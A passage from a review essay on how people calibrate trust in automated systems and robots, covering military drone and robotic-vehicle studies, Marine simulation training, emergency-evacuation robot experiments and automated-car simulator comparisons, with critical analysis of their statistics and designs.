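| A | 7 | 7 | Stays the same | Good |
| B | 1 | 1 | Stays the same | Overtrust |
| C | 1 | 6 | Falls | Nearly right |
| D | 7 | 30 | Falls | Undertrust |

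A researcher who records only whether trust changed cannot tell crew A from crew B. Crew C's trust falls because its members have learned something, and a training course that prevented the fall would have left them worse informed. In *Maintaining Human-AI Trust*, a doctoral thesis on repairing trust in robots and drones, Kox (2025) also regards some losses of trust as a useful response to poor performance. She is most concerned with cases where people lose trust in a machine that still deserves it.

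The script contained most of what Johnson and colleagues needed to check calibration. The five missions had 59 possible targets and four planned failures involving the pilot, including the combined one, for a planned failure rate of roughly 7%. The researchers could have asked each participant how many of the next 50 targets the pilot would get wrong. An answer of three or four would have been about right, while zero would have indicated overtrust and 20 undertrust. Ordinary misunderstandings would raise the true figure a little, but the researchers could have counted those too.

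The warned crews were arguably better calibrated anyway. The pilot worked most of the time, so if the control crews stopped trusting it because of a few failures, they trusted it too little, and the warning protected the other crews from the same mistake. A crew that already expects failures also has little reason to change its mind when a few occur, so steady trust is roughly what good calibration would look like.

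But this account has trouble with where the groups ended up. Suppose a warned crew starts out expecting failures on 10% of targets and an unwarned crew expects 1%, and each holds its view as firmly as if it had already seen 20 targets. After 59 more targets with four failures, a crew that simply adds up the evidence would expect a failure rate of

(failures expected in the first 20 + 4) ÷ (20 + 59).

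For the warned crew this is 6 ÷ 79, or 7.6%, and for the unwarned crew it is 4.2 ÷ 79, or 5.3%. The unwarned crew's trust has fallen a lot and the warned crew's has risen slightly, but the unwarned crew still trusts the pilot a little more. If two crews start with different expectations and weigh the same evidence in the same way, their levels of trust should get closer, but the crew that started with more trust should still have more. In the experiment, however, the warned crews finished with the higher trust.

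So the participants probably based their trust on something other than the number of failures. They may have judged the pilot against their expectations, so that an expected failure reduced their trust less than a surprising one. Johnson and colleagues favour an explanation like this. The warning may also have given crews a reason to excuse the pilot, since people forgive a prototype for things they would hold against a finished product.

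The timing of the questionnaire could also matter, because crews completed the second one straight after the mission with the hijacking. *How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025) found in a driving simulator that trust fell immediately after an automation failure and then recovered fully. Control crews might have given higher ratings after another quiet mission.

People's trust ratings can also stay the same when a machine's performance changes. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024) gave people an automated aid for identifying colours. Its reliability rose from 50% to 100% during the task for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other. The two groups' trust ratings didn't differ, but how much they depended on the aid followed its reliability. If this is common, a steady answer to "I trusted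 the pilot" is weak evidence about what a crew has learned, and researchers would do better to watch what people do.

Johnson and colleagues' task gave them little chance to do so. Only the pilot could steer the aircraft, so a crew that distrusted the pilot could either keep working with it or give up. The researchers offer this as one reason calibration training didn't improve performance.

An explanation from the machine can keep trust steady too. Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues (2024), in *The Journey or the Destination*, sent 82 people on a virtual military mission with a robot that left the planned route. Trust dropped when the robot gave no explanation but held when it gave regular updates and explained the detour. The detour turned out better than the original plan for some participants and worse for others. This affected trust about equally with or without the explanation, so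 the explanation supported trust even when the robot's choice had turned out badly. That need not be overtrust, because a good decision can have a bad outcome, but it does mean that a robot that explains itself fluently could keep people's trust whether or not it has earned it.

### When people can reject the machine's advice

More recent experiments have tested warnings in tasks where people can overrule the software. In several from the University of Western Australia, participants manage uncrewed vehicles in a simulation. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* describes one version, in which 73 undergraduates completed 150 short missions. For each mission, a map shows a search area and two vehicles, which may travel by air, land or water, and the participant chooses the better one.

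*Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) used a task of this kind to test warnings about trust. Participants agreed or disagreed with the software's advice on each mission. In one group, participants whose trust was inappropriate received a message telling them to take their time and check the display carefully. The messages did not help people tell good advice from bad. Greater transparency, meaning more information about how the software works and reaches its advice, improved their accuracy and reduced their workload.

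This matches Johnson and colleagues' finding that a warning about the machine did not improve performance. It also weakens their explanation, because these participants were free to reject the advice and the warning still didn't help. Whether a warning helps may depend on how much information it gives. A message to be careful doesn't identify the mistake, but a display of the software's reasoning might.

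A civilian experiment had a similar result. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), people classified images of cells by colour, and a simulated AI system gave wrong recommendations on one type of image. People warned that the system could make errors still misclassified 32% of those images while using it, compared with 35% for people who weren't warned and 4% for people working without the system. The warning seemed to help more in the second phase of the experiment, when warned people misclassified 15% and unwarned people 24%.

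The software can also report how confident it is in each piece of advice. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, tested this with uncrewed vehicles by labelling the software's advice as somewhat or highly confident. The labels did not improve accuracy overall, while transparency again did. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* (2025) reports a better result for image labelling. Its system learned to produce confidence scores that matched its real accuracy more closely, and people over-relied and under-relied on it less. Trust rose by about 34% in one round of the experiment and 52% in another. The proposed explanation, which makes sense, is that a confidence score can help people decide whether to accept advice only if it is lower when the advice is wrong.

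Nearly all these participants were civilians, many of them students, and how well they represent a trained crew is uncertain. Kox tested this by running the same experiment with a civilian sample and a military one. Participants searched two abandoned buildings in a simulation with the help of a small drone, which failed to warn them of a hazard halfway through. For some participants, the drone's reports had included a level of certainty, such as 80% that an area was clear.

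Stating the uncertainty raised trust overall. Among civilians it also reduced the loss of trust after the drone's mistake, much as the warnings seem to have done for Johnson and colleagues' crews. Kox did not find that reduction in the military sample. An apology from the drone after the mistake also helped trust recover, but only among civilians. These results are a reason to repeat Johnson and colleagues' experiment with working drone crews before assuming that the same warning would steady their trust. They don't prove that soldiers respond differently, since an effect can reach significance in one sample and miss it in another by chance.

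## Marines who met a robot in a game before working with the real one

Johnson and colleagues' drone crews never worked with a real aircraft. In *This Is My Robot*, a master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, Marine Corps major Daniel Yurkovich (2020) had Marines play a computer game and then work with a real robot. He expected infantry battalions to receive robots that cost too much and need too much maintenance for daily practice, and a game could supply some of that practice. He also thought Marines wouldn't use robots they didn't understand.

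Yurkovich compared two ways of using such a game. A Marine can learn what a finished robot does, or train the robot's software by example. Yurkovich expected Marines to trust a robot more if they had trained it themselves. Earlier evidence was mixed. He describes an on-screen experiment by Robert Gutzwiller and John Reeder in which people chose search plans from human-trained software more often than plans from software trained without human help, but trusted the human-trained software's plans less. Those people were rating software that someone else had trained, whereas Yurkovich wanted each Marine to judge software he had trained himself.

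### The game and the live task

The experiment took place in February 2020 at an urban warfare training area at Camp Lejeune, North Carolina. Yurkovich planned for 50 infantry Marines, but he lost two days to bad weather and the unit's own training, and only 40 took part. All were men, ranking from lance corporal to sergeant, and 37 were in the last week of an advanced infantry course.

In the game, each Marine drove a virtual copy of a small ground robot through five lessons. He made 16 runs along hallways, searched one room, entered rooms five times, dealt with ten unusual objects and crossed a courtyard six times.

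The live task counted as a live simulation in the Pentagon's scheme. The Marine played a squad leader about to send Marines into the building next door. The real robot went first, crossing a courtyard that contained a cardboard box, then entering the building and searching four rooms. Its camera view appeared on a laptop in front of him. On a second laptop he counted red blocks and typed in the number, 70 times, to stand in for the coordination a squad leader does in a fight. He had already done the counting task once on its own for comparison. Eye-tracking glasses recorded where he looked. The run ended when he said he was ready to send his Marines in, and nobody had to enter the building.

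### What the researchers told the Marines

Yurkovich assigned 19 Marines to a teaching group and 21 to a learning group. The researchers told the teaching group that the robot was learning from how they played, and an on-screen diagram of a neural network changed after each repetition. The researchers told the learning group that the game would show what the robot could do, and that its autonomous mode was the best in Silicon Valley.

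In fact the robot had no autonomous mode, and the game did not record how anyone played. A hidden operator drove the real robot by remote control. Before the live task, each Marine chose whether to steer the robot himself or use the autonomous mode, but the choice was fake. If he asked to steer, two researchers pretended that the controller would not connect, said the previous participant had dropped it, and asked him to accept the autonomous mode. For the teaching group, a researcher also pretended to load the Marine's training onto the robot. Yurkovich explained the deceptions afterwards and asked each Marine again for permission to use his data.

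To make the teaching story believable, the hidden operator posed as the game's creator and sat in the room while those Marines played. He noted how fast each Marine crossed the courtyard, whether they inspected boxes or peeked into rooms before entering, and how they searched the rooms. He then drove the real robot the way that Marine had played. For the learning group, he drove the same route at the same speed every time.

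The two groups therefore differed in more than their beliefs. The robot behaved differently for each group in the live task, and the teaching group apparently had an extra person watching them play. Either difference could have affected the results.

### What the measures showed

| Measure | Teaching group | Learning group | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the autonomous mode | 12 of 19 (63%) | 9 of 21 (43%) | .167 |
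| Average glances at the robot's screen | 37.2 | 36.6 | .82 |
| Average change in total time on the counting task | 93 seconds | 54 seconds | .47 |
| Average trust score, out of 7 | 4.79 | 4.96 | .75 |
| Average time in the game | 1,150 seconds | 898 seconds | .029 |

The trust score comes from the 12-item Checklist, which the Marines completed after the live task. Yurkovich treated fewer glances at the robot and a smaller change in the counting task as signs of trust. He also compared how long the Marines looked at each screen (p = .459) and how their reaction times changed (p = .526). Only time in the game differed significantly. The teaching group spent about 19 minutes on the same lessons that took the learning group 15, which Yurkovich reads as a sign that they took training the robot seriously.

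That result is weaker than it looks. Yurkovich, McGuire and colleagues (2020) report in *This is my robot*, a conference paper on the same experiment, that the test was for a difference in one direction only. A test in both directions would have given a p-value of about .06. The reported effect size of 3.0 standard deviations also seems to be a mistake. The figures labelled as standard deviations fit the rest of the calculation only if they are standard errors, which are much smaller, and correcting this reduces the effect to about 1 standard deviation. The calculation also implies that the researchers had times for only about 20 of the 40 Marines. A Marine who thinks the game's creator is watching may also simply play more carefully.

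*Robots are coming to Marine units* (Marine Corps Times, 2021) said the main takeaway was that Marines won't trust AI unless they understand it and train with it regularly. Yurkovich started from that assumption, and his experiment did not test it.

### What the lack of a difference means

Yurkovich blames the inconclusive results on having too few participants, which is a fair explanation for the choice of mode. The teaching group chose autonomy 20 percentage points more often, as predicted, but a rough 95% confidence interval runs from 10 points less often to 50 points more often. The data are consistent with either a strong preference for a robot one has trained or no preference.

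The survey is more informative. The teaching group's trust was 0.17 points lower than that of Marines using a robot they had not trained, with a 95% interval from 0.68 lower to 0.34 higher. Yurkovich had planned the experiment to detect an effect of 0.72 standard deviations, or about 0.57 points on this survey, so the result is evidence against a benefit of that size. The ten missing Marines probably made little difference, since their absence reduced the chance of detecting such an effect from 80% to about 72%. He would have needed roughly 280 Marines in each group to detect a difference of 0.17 points.

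Some of the measures also may not have captured trust well. A Marine might keep glancing at the robot because he distrusts it or, as Yurkovich himself notes, because he wants to see how his pupil is doing. Nobody could take control of the robot during the live task, so there was little reliance to observe. It would have helped to record how much of the building the robot had searched when each Marine said he was ready to send his team, but the thesis does not list this among its measures. Yurkovich also acknowledges that Marines lost nothing by not trusting the robot.

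The larger problem is that both groups played the game, so their trust scores of nearly 5 out of 7 can't be compared with scores from Marines who hadn't. Yurkovich also didn't measure trust before the game, or between the game and the live task, so he couldn't track changes within each group. He didn't plan any failures by the live robot or measure its reliability, so he couldn't tell whether the Marines trusted it too much or too little. The experiment could test whether Marines' belief that they had taught the robot changed their trust in it, but not whether simulation raised, lowered or calibrated that trust.

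### A design that could measure the transfer of trust

For a follow-up, Yurkovich suggests surveying trust before and after, adding competition so that the Marines have something to lose, and letting them watch a playback of what the robot has learned. These changes are sensible, but testing whether trust carries over from the game to the real robot also requires a group that gets no simulation.

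One workable design would assign Marines at random to three groups. The first would spend an hour reading about the robot. The second would spend an hour playing a game in which the robot never makes a mistake. The third would spend an hour playing a version in which the robot fails as often as the real one and under the same conditions.

The real robot would then search 20 rooms and report whether each was clear. Before it started, the Marine would estimate how many of the 20 reports would be wrong. Five would be wrong, mostly those about cluttered rooms. A hidden operator could stage these errors, or engineers could use real software whose error rate they had already measured. After each report, the Marine would either accept it or send someone to check. Checking would take time, and accepting a false "clear" would result in a simulated casualty.

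The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Group | Errors expected in 20 rooms | Correct reports accepted, of 15 | Wrong reports accepted, of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No simulation | 8 | 8 | 1 |
| Game with a flawless robot | 1 | 15 | 5 |
| Game with realistic errors | 5 | 13 | 1 |

In this example, Marines who played the flawless game trust the real robot as much as the simulated one, and this does harm. The realistic game helps, because Marines who played it accept five more correct reports than the group without simulation, and no more wrong ones. The flawless game would probably score highest on a trust survey.

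The first few rooms would be worth analyzing separately because they show most clearly what the Marines carried over from the game. By the twentieth room, the Marines have also learned a good deal from the real robot, and the groups may have become more alike.

### Why skill can transfer when calibration doesn't

Researchers who study flight training have a standard measure of how much live practice a simulator saves, called the transfer effectiveness ratio:

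(live practice needed without simulation − live practice needed after it) ÷ simulator practice.

Suppose a Marine needs 10 hours with the real robot to pass a driving test, but only 7 after spending 4 hours in the game. The ratio is (10 − 7) ÷ 4, or 0.75, so each hour in the game saves 45 minutes of live practice. If another 4 hours in the game cuts live practice to 6 hours, the overall ratio falls to 0.5, because each of those extra hours saved only 15 minutes. A ratio below 1 can still be worthwhile, since an hour in a game is usually much cheaper than an hour with a robot. A negative ratio means that people learned habits in the simulator that they then had to unlearn.

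The ratio measures how quickly people reach a standard of performance, so a simulator can score well on it and still leave them with the wrong idea of when to trust the robot. Driving skill depends mainly on the controls and how the robot responds to them. If the game gets these slightly wrong, drivers adjust almost at once on the real robot, because they hit the doorframe if they turn too late. Calibrated trust depends on how often the robot fails and in what conditions, which a game may leave out entirely. People can correct a mistaken expectation about this only when the real robot fails and they notice.

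The same formula can be applied to calibration. Suppose the real robot misjudges 20% of rooms, and a Marine counts as calibrated once the error rate he expects is within five percentage points of that. He starts out expecting 10%, and holds this view as firmly as if he had already seen ten rooms with one error. If he goes straight to the real robot and it errs at its usual rate, he reaches 15% after ten rooms:

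(1 + 2) ÷ (10 + 10) = 15%.

Now suppose he first watches the robot search 40 rooms in the game without a mistake, and gives them the same weight as real ones. His expected error rate falls to 1 in 50, or 2%, and he needs 130 real rooms to get back to 15%:

(1 + 26) ÷ (50 + 130) = 15%.

The transfer effectiveness ratio for calibration is (10 − 130) ÷ 40, or −3. Each simulated room has added three to the number of real rooms he needs to calibrate his trust, even though the same game may have saved hours of driving practice. A Marine who gave simulated rooms less weight would need fewer real ones to recover.

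### The Army's Wingman vehicles

The US Army's Wingman programme has taken crews from a simulator to real vehicles. A crew in one Humvee controls a second, uncrewed Humvee that carries a machine gun. The crew drives it by remote control or sets waypoints for it to follow. The software can help find and track targets, but people decide whether to fire. The simulator runs the real vehicle's software on a tabletop.

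*US Army Wingman Joint Capability Technology Demonstration (JCTD)* (Schaefer, Brewer and colleagues, 2019) describes a week in October 2018 when the first two military crews used the Wingman system, at Fort Benning, Georgia. One crew had four soldiers and the other had four Marines, and each crew had an engineer as driver. After classroom and simulator training, the crews made runs on a real range, some without ammunition, some with blanks and some with live rounds. The robotic vehicle had to stand still during the live-fire runs.

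The simulator differed from the real vehicle in ways that mattered for both skill and trust. The gunners practised on a gamepad because the real control handle, which had different buttons and sensitivity, wasn't available. The simulator also had a feature that automatically turned the gun towards a target another crew member had marked. Both crews found it very helpful, but the engineers had not activated it on the real vehicle, so the real vehicle was less capable in this respect than the simulated one.

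On the range, the gun sometimes jumped or misfired, and during one live run it kept firing after the gunner released the safety switch. Crew members said that losing the connection to the robotic vehicle damaged their trust and that the unreliable weapon made them feel unsafe. They asked for training that included such faults and for more varied scenarios, because practising one scenario too much could make a crew overconfident. Hawley's team had made a similar complaint about Patriot drills.

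Each run had a maximum score of 700. On the last day, the soldiers scored 677 without ammunition and 563 with live rounds, while the Marines scored 579 and 327. The lower live scores don't reflect only the crews' performance, because technical faults interrupted the live runs and nobody had to hit anything in the runs without ammunition. All of the crews in the study by Schaefer and colleagues used the simulator, so these scores can't show how much it helped.

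A larger Army experiment at Fort Carson, Colorado, in 2020 showed that crews can perform well with a robotic vehicle they don't much trust. *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* (Brewer, Baker and colleagues, 2022) reports that soldiers trained in simulation and then on real robotic vehicles before a live-fire test. Three of the four crews scored 600 or more out of 700, while a novice crew scored 299. But when soldiers rated the vehicle's trustworthiness on a seven-point scale, the drivers' average was 1.57 and the gunners' was 3.50.

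The soldiers had done many tasks by hand, so their scores don't show that they relied on the automation or that it worked well. Low trust may have been appropriate, since the vehicles were early prototypes with technical faults. The gunners also gave the vehicle's self-driving a low rating, although they hadn't used it, and Brewer and colleagues suggest that the drivers may have influenced them. The researchers report no separate trust ratings from the simulator stage, so it is unclear whether the soldiers distrusted the vehicle from the start or lost confidence after using the real one.

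Other Wingman research has used only the simulator. The U.S. Army news article *Research suggests Soldiers, AI are trusting one another* describes a study in which West Point cadets operated the simulated vehicles. The headline goes further than the findings in the study's report. Schaefer, Brewer and colleagues (2020), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, conclude that questionnaires and performance ratings miss part of the trust within a team, and recommend combining several kinds of measure.

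A more recent Army programme includes one important element of a proper test, a live machine whose success rate varies. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports data from 114 soldiers at six events, including a virtual experiment, mock battles and live-fire trials. In one trial, 18 soldiers used drones that dropped training rounds on targets. The researchers split them into three groups, which had different levels of success with the drones, and surveyed their trust before training, after training and after using the drones. The trial ended when all three drones broke.

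The researchers also built mistakes that operators and machines had made in earlier exercises into the virtual experiment, which should make its failures more realistic. But the numbers of participants at the separate events add up to exactly 114, which suggests that the researchers did not follow the same soldiers from the simulator to the range. When Mezzacappa and colleagues published their account in 2025, they were still analysing the data and gave no results on trust. Their first analysis of the questionnaire they had written for soldiers suggested that it might not measure trust clearly.

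## The same task in virtual and physical settings: rescue robots and automated cars

None of the military experiments described so far isolated the effect of simulation on people's trust in a real machine. For instance, the Marines who met a robot in a game had no comparison group that went straight to the real one. Civilian researchers have come closer by comparing virtual and physical versions of self-driving cars and of robots that lead people out of buildings. Military readers have to rely on these results because no army can randomly assign crews to go into battle with or without simulator training. The Air Force Office of Scientific Research helped fund the rescue robot work, so applying it to military settings is not far-fetched.

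### A staged fire

Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, tested whether people would follow a robot in an emergency after seeing it make mistakes. Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes the set-up. The researchers recruited 42 volunteers, most of them college students, without telling them the experiment's purpose. Each volunteer followed a robot with "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side to a conference room, filled in a survey about robots and read a magazine article. The robot, which a hidden researcher controlled, took some volunteers into the wrong room first and drove around in a circle twice.

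While the volunteers were in the conference room, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, they saw the robot, now lit with red lights, pointing its arms towards an exit at the back of the building. The doorway they had entered through was in the other direction and had exit signs.

All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, including the 13 who had watched it make a mistake a few minutes earlier. Thirteen is a small group, but the 95% confidence interval for the share of people who would follow a robot after such a mistake is still about 75% to 100%.

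The researchers also tried worse failures on a few more volunteers. In one version the robot stopped moving and an experimenter said it had broken down, but people still followed it when the alarm went off. In another it pointed towards a dark room blocked by furniture. Some people went that way, and most did not leave by the safe route they had used to enter. Volunteers questioned the robot only when it made an obvious mistake during the emergency itself. The researchers suspect the robot had become an authority figure to people under time pressure.

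Volunteers who followed the robot relied on it, but they may not have trusted it. Wagner, Robinette and Howard (2018) warn in *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon* that an observer can mistake a choice for trust when the person saw no alternative. A volunteer who had forgotten the way in, or who assumed that the experimenters wanted everyone to follow the robot, would have behaved the same way as one who trusted it.

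### The same group's virtual buildings

The result surprised the researchers because their virtual experiments had suggested the opposite. *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017), first submitted in 2015, describes two online experiments with 106 and 129 people. In each of two rounds, participants chose whether to have a robot guide them, then used arrow keys to find the exit from a maze of simulated offices. One robot could reach the exit within 30 seconds, another took a roundabout route of 90 seconds, and a third went to a corner with no exit and stopped. Participants had a reason to hurry, either a cash bonus for a quick exit or the simulated survival of their character.

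Self-reported trust fell by 53% when the robot performed poorly. People's answers matched their choices fairly well, with a correlation of .745 (1 would be a perfect match). If half the participants had said they trusted the robot and half had chosen to use it, that correlation would mean about 87 in 100 acted as they answered. Evidently, many people stopped relying on the robot after it failed in the virtual maze, while nobody in the main staged fire did.

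Participants in the group's first virtual study had seemed similarly cautious. In *Trust in Emergency Evacuation Robots*, Robinette and Howard had 15 male students escape from a virtual shopping mall on their own computers. Only five followed the robot in all six scenarios that included one. Four said they lost trust in the robot when it passed a clearly marked exit to reach one further away, much as the real robot did in the smoke.

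A later online experiment is easier to compare with the fire because its task was almost the same. In *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies*, Nayyar and Wagner had a robot lead 480 people to a virtual meeting room, either directly or in a figure of eight around an office. An emergency message and a 40-second countdown then appeared on the screen. In some conditions one robot led people towards an exit, and in others several robots stood at junctions and pointed. The table gives the share of people who followed.

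| Setting | Robot had made no mistake | Robot had made a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Staged fire in a real building | 13 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| Online, robot leads the way | 75% | 60% |
| Online, robots stand and point | 27% | 19% |
| Online, robot leads the way while a crowd runs elsewhere | 45% | 12% |

If the true rate of following the robot after a mistake had also been 60% in the real building, the chance of all 13 people following it would have been about 0.1% (0.6^13). The real robot also seems to have pointed from where it stood, so the 19% in the third row is arguably the fairer comparison, and using it makes the gap even wider.

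It is less certain that the mistake itself mattered more online. With about 60 people in each condition, a drop from 75% to 60% could be chance (p ≈ .08). Among 13 people, a drop of that size would be only two people, so the staged-fire experiment could easily have missed it. The large effect appeared when a virtual crowd was running the other way. A mistake may reduce trust in a robot most when people have somebody else to follow, and the volunteers in the real hallway had only an exit sign as an alternative.

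People also have to notice a failure before it can change their minds. In pilot tests for the maze, Robinette and colleagues tried a robot that searched everywhere except near the exit, and some participants followed it for more than 15 minutes. Others did not understand that a robot stuck against a wall had failed. The researchers dropped these failures, partly because the sessions took too long, so their 53% applies to failures that people can recognise. Even with Nayyar and Wagner's figure of eight, only 64% of people in a pilot test thought the robot's guidance was bad. Some of the 13 volunteers in the real building may not have thought the detour was bad guidance either.

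### The virtual-reality replication

*Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* compares the two settings directly. For this later study, Wagner's group repeated an earlier physical experiment in a virtual-reality copy of the same surroundings. They pre-registered the study, recording their plans before collecting the data, which makes it harder to pick a flattering comparison afterwards. In both settings, people followed a robot to a location and began reading an article. A fire alarm sounded, and the robot tried to lead them to a distant, unfamiliar exit when closer and more familiar ones were available. *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation* (Nayyar, Paik and colleagues, 2023) describes a physical experiment of this kind, in which the researchers set off a smoke alarm on unsuspecting participants.

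In both settings, people chose similar exits, took about as long to get out and trusted the robot about as much. The researchers also used movements recorded in virtual reality to predict where people would walk in the real building, with an average error of 0.42 centimetres. *Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* (2023) had based similar models on 14 people in a physical evacuation. An average error as small as 0.42 centimetres presumably means the model predicts only a moment ahead. The result is good evidence that people walk alike in both settings, but it is weak evidence about trust.

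This is the best evidence so far that a simulation can reproduce how people respond to a robot in an emergency. But it doesn't overturn the earlier contrast between the virtual mazes and the staged fire, where the results differed on what people do after a robot makes a mistake. The summary of this experiment mentions no mistake by the robot before the alarm. And if nearly everyone follows the robot in both settings, as in the 2016 fire, the matching results can't show whether people would abandon a bad robot equally readily in both.

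### Why the results may be compatible

The virtual experiments varied widely in how closely they resembled being in a building. In the mazes, people sat at home and pressed arrow keys. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Wagner, Holbrook and colleagues, 2022) describes a far more immersive system. A participant first talks to a physical robot, then puts on a headset and finds the same robot in a virtual copy of the room. Special footwear lets the participant walk through the virtual building from a swivelling seat. When the virtual fire starts, smoke fills the hallways and bystanders collapse.

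The robot's presence also seems to matter. Wagner, Robinette and Howard cite an experiment in which people threw books in the trash when a robot in the room told them to, but not when it told them over a video link. A headset may restore some of that presence, and introducing people to the physical robot may restore more.

Using the same layout in both settings would remove another difference. The maze and the real building had different corridors and exits, which could have led people to choose differently. People also chose under different conditions. In the maze, they decided whether to use the robot before the round started, just after seeing it fail at the same job. In the real building, they had a survey to complete and an article to read between the robot's mistake and the alarm, and the robot had failed at finding a meeting room, a slightly different job from finding an exit. Their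 trust may have partly recovered in the meantime, as trust did among the drivers Ebinger and colleagues tested in a simulator.

A simulation can also get one thing right and another wrong. Robinette, Wagner and Howard (2016), in *Assessment of Robot to Human Instruction Conveyance Modalities*, showed people a robot's gestures in a virtual environment, on video or in person, and asked what the robot was telling them to do. In all but one comparison, people understood the instructions about equally well in each setting. The researchers did not test whether people would follow the instructions, and people can understand an instruction without following it.

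The consequences of a wrong choice differed too. In a virtual maze, a participant who followed a bad robot lost a bonus or a simulated life. In a smoky hallway, she might have thought she could be hurt. But the physical emergency was also staged, so the replication compared a virtual simulation with what the Pentagon would call a live simulation. Wagner, Holbrook and colleagues explain why researchers can't make the emergency much more realistic. Participants know they are in an experiment, so an unconvincing emergency yields doubtful data, but a convincing one might make them panic and get hurt.

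### One driving program, two vehicles

*Trust in an Autonomously driven Simulator and Vehicle Performing Maneuvers* (Morgan, Williams and colleagues, 2018) compared a simulator and a road vehicle that used the same software to make driving decisions. The researchers, based in Bristol, recruited 46 volunteers aged 22 to 78. In the simulator, a volunteer sat in a stationary Land Rover surrounded by projector screens. The road vehicle, called the Wildcat, drove around a university campus at no more than 20 miles an hour. Half the volunteers started with the simulator and half with the Wildcat.

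Each circuit took about ten minutes and included seven kinds of turn at T-junctions, some with other traffic and some without. The software always gave way to approaching vehicles. After each turn, a researcher asked the volunteer to rate from 0 to 10 how much they had trusted the vehicle. Average trust was 7.86 in the simulator and 7.76 on the road.

The difference in trust between the simulator and the road vehicle varied by turn. For left turns out of a side road, volunteers trusted the simulator more (F(1, 36) = 19.36, p < .001), and the published statistics imply a gap of about 0.8 points. For right turns, the differences were not significant. The overall gap is only 0.1 because the road vehicle scored higher on some other turns. The simulator received both the highest average for any turn (8.37) and the lowest (7.39).

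Morgan and colleagues found that trust for right turns on the road was higher when other traffic was present, although they had expected it to be lower. They suggest that the turn felt more controlled because the vehicle waited first. In the simulator, the same effect appeared when the vehicle turned right into a side road but wasn't significant when it turned right out of one.

Simulator sickness reduced the sample. Of the 46 volunteers, 41 completed at least one simulator circuit, 38 completed at least two and 35 completed all three. Only 37 were included in the direct comparison with the Wildcat. People who feel ill may well trust a vehicle less, so leaving them out could have raised the simulator's average rating. If the nine missing volunteers had rated it 5 on average, including them would lower its score to about 7.3, almost half a point below the road vehicle's, assuming their road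 ratings were typical. Jerky movement at some simulated junctions may also have affected the ratings.

The Wildcat had a safety driver who could take over at any moment. Volunteers could also trigger an emergency stop, and marshals around the circuit stayed in contact with a control centre. These precautions were necessary, but a volunteer who gave the Wildcat an 8 may have been rating them as well as the vehicle. A passenger who would never ride in it alone could give the same score. The precautions also made the road trial nearly as safe as the simulator, which may be one reason the average scores were so close.

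### Why equal averages do not prove equal calibration

Average trust can be the same in the simulator and on the road even when every volunteer's trust differs between the two. If half the volunteers rate the road vehicle two points higher than the simulated one and the other half rate it two points lower, the averages match, although no volunteer's simulator rating correctly predicted their rating on the road.

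Trust ratings can also carry over because they depend more on the person than on the machine. Someone who rates everything highly will give a simulated vehicle and a real one similar scores without having learned anything about either. In Morgan and colleagues' experiment, volunteers who trusted technology more in general tended to rate both vehicles higher, with correlations of .28 to .54 in the simulator and .35 to .50 on the road. Many of the volunteers had also answered an advertisement for a study about automated vehicles, so they may have already liked the idea.

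Even if every volunteer gave identical ratings in both settings, calibration would require the machine to perform equally well in both. Using the same decision software doesn't guarantee this. A program that decides correctly when it has the correct positions of the other cars will decide badly if its sensors miss one, and a simulator may supply those positions directly. Morgan and colleagues did not stage failures or compare the ratings with error rates in either setting. Their volunteers were also passengers with no driving decisions to make, so the ratings measure attitude and almost no reliance.

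### Cyclists, pedestrians and a second road trial

The same research project ran a larger trial with the Wildcat and the simulator, reported in *Cyclist and pedestrian trust in automated vehicles* (Parkin, Crawford and colleagues, 2022). The trial recruited 134 people who mainly drove, cycled or walked. A member of the research team rode a bicycle or pushed a pushchair in front of the real vehicle, and computer-generated figures did the same in the simulator. Of the 134 participants, 76 completed enough circuits in both settings for a comparison. Their average trust ratings, again out of 10, were as follows.

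| Manoeuvre | On the road | In the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Driving over an empty zebra crossing | 8.5 | 7.5 |
| Stopping for a pedestrian at the crossing | 8.1 | 8.2 |
| Passing a parked car | 7.8 | 7.9 |
| Giving way to a cyclist, then passing a parked car | 8.3 | 7.9 |
| Turning right into an empty side road | 8.1 | 7.9 |
| Giving way to a pedestrian, then turning right | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Giving way to a cyclist, then turning right | 8.2 | 8.2 |

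Most of the pairs are close. The largest gap, at the empty crossing, is probably because the crossing came just after the start of the simulator run, when the sudden acceleration and noise seemed to startle people. Ratings for the crossing rose on the second run.

In the parked-car scenario, people on the road trusted the vehicle half a point more when they saw it give way to a cyclist. In the simulator, giving way made no difference to trust, and this contrast between the settings was statistically significant (p < .001). Parkin and colleagues therefore advise caution about relying on simulation alone. For calibrating trust, this result matters more than the averages, because the simulator did not reproduce a change in trust that resulted from the vehicle's behaviour.

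The comparison was not exact for cyclists and pedestrians, who sat inside the simulated vehicle but watched the real one from the pavement. Safety and insurance rules kept them from meeting the real vehicle on the road. Their ratings still followed much the same pattern as those of drivers, who sat inside both.

### Real danger and an enemy

Nobody in these experiments faced the kind of loss a soldier faces. Wagner and colleagues, who also define trust in terms of risk, calculate that risk by multiplying each possible loss by its probability and adding the results. A simulator can reproduce how often a machine fails, but not the losses that a real failure causes.

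An invented example shows what this does to reliance. A driver believes that an automated vehicle will fail at 5 in 100 dangerous crossings, and that she would fail at 2 if she drove herself. Driving herself takes effort, which she values at 1 point. If a failure costs *L* points, she will leave the crossing to the vehicle when

0.05 × *L* < 0.02 × *L* + 1,

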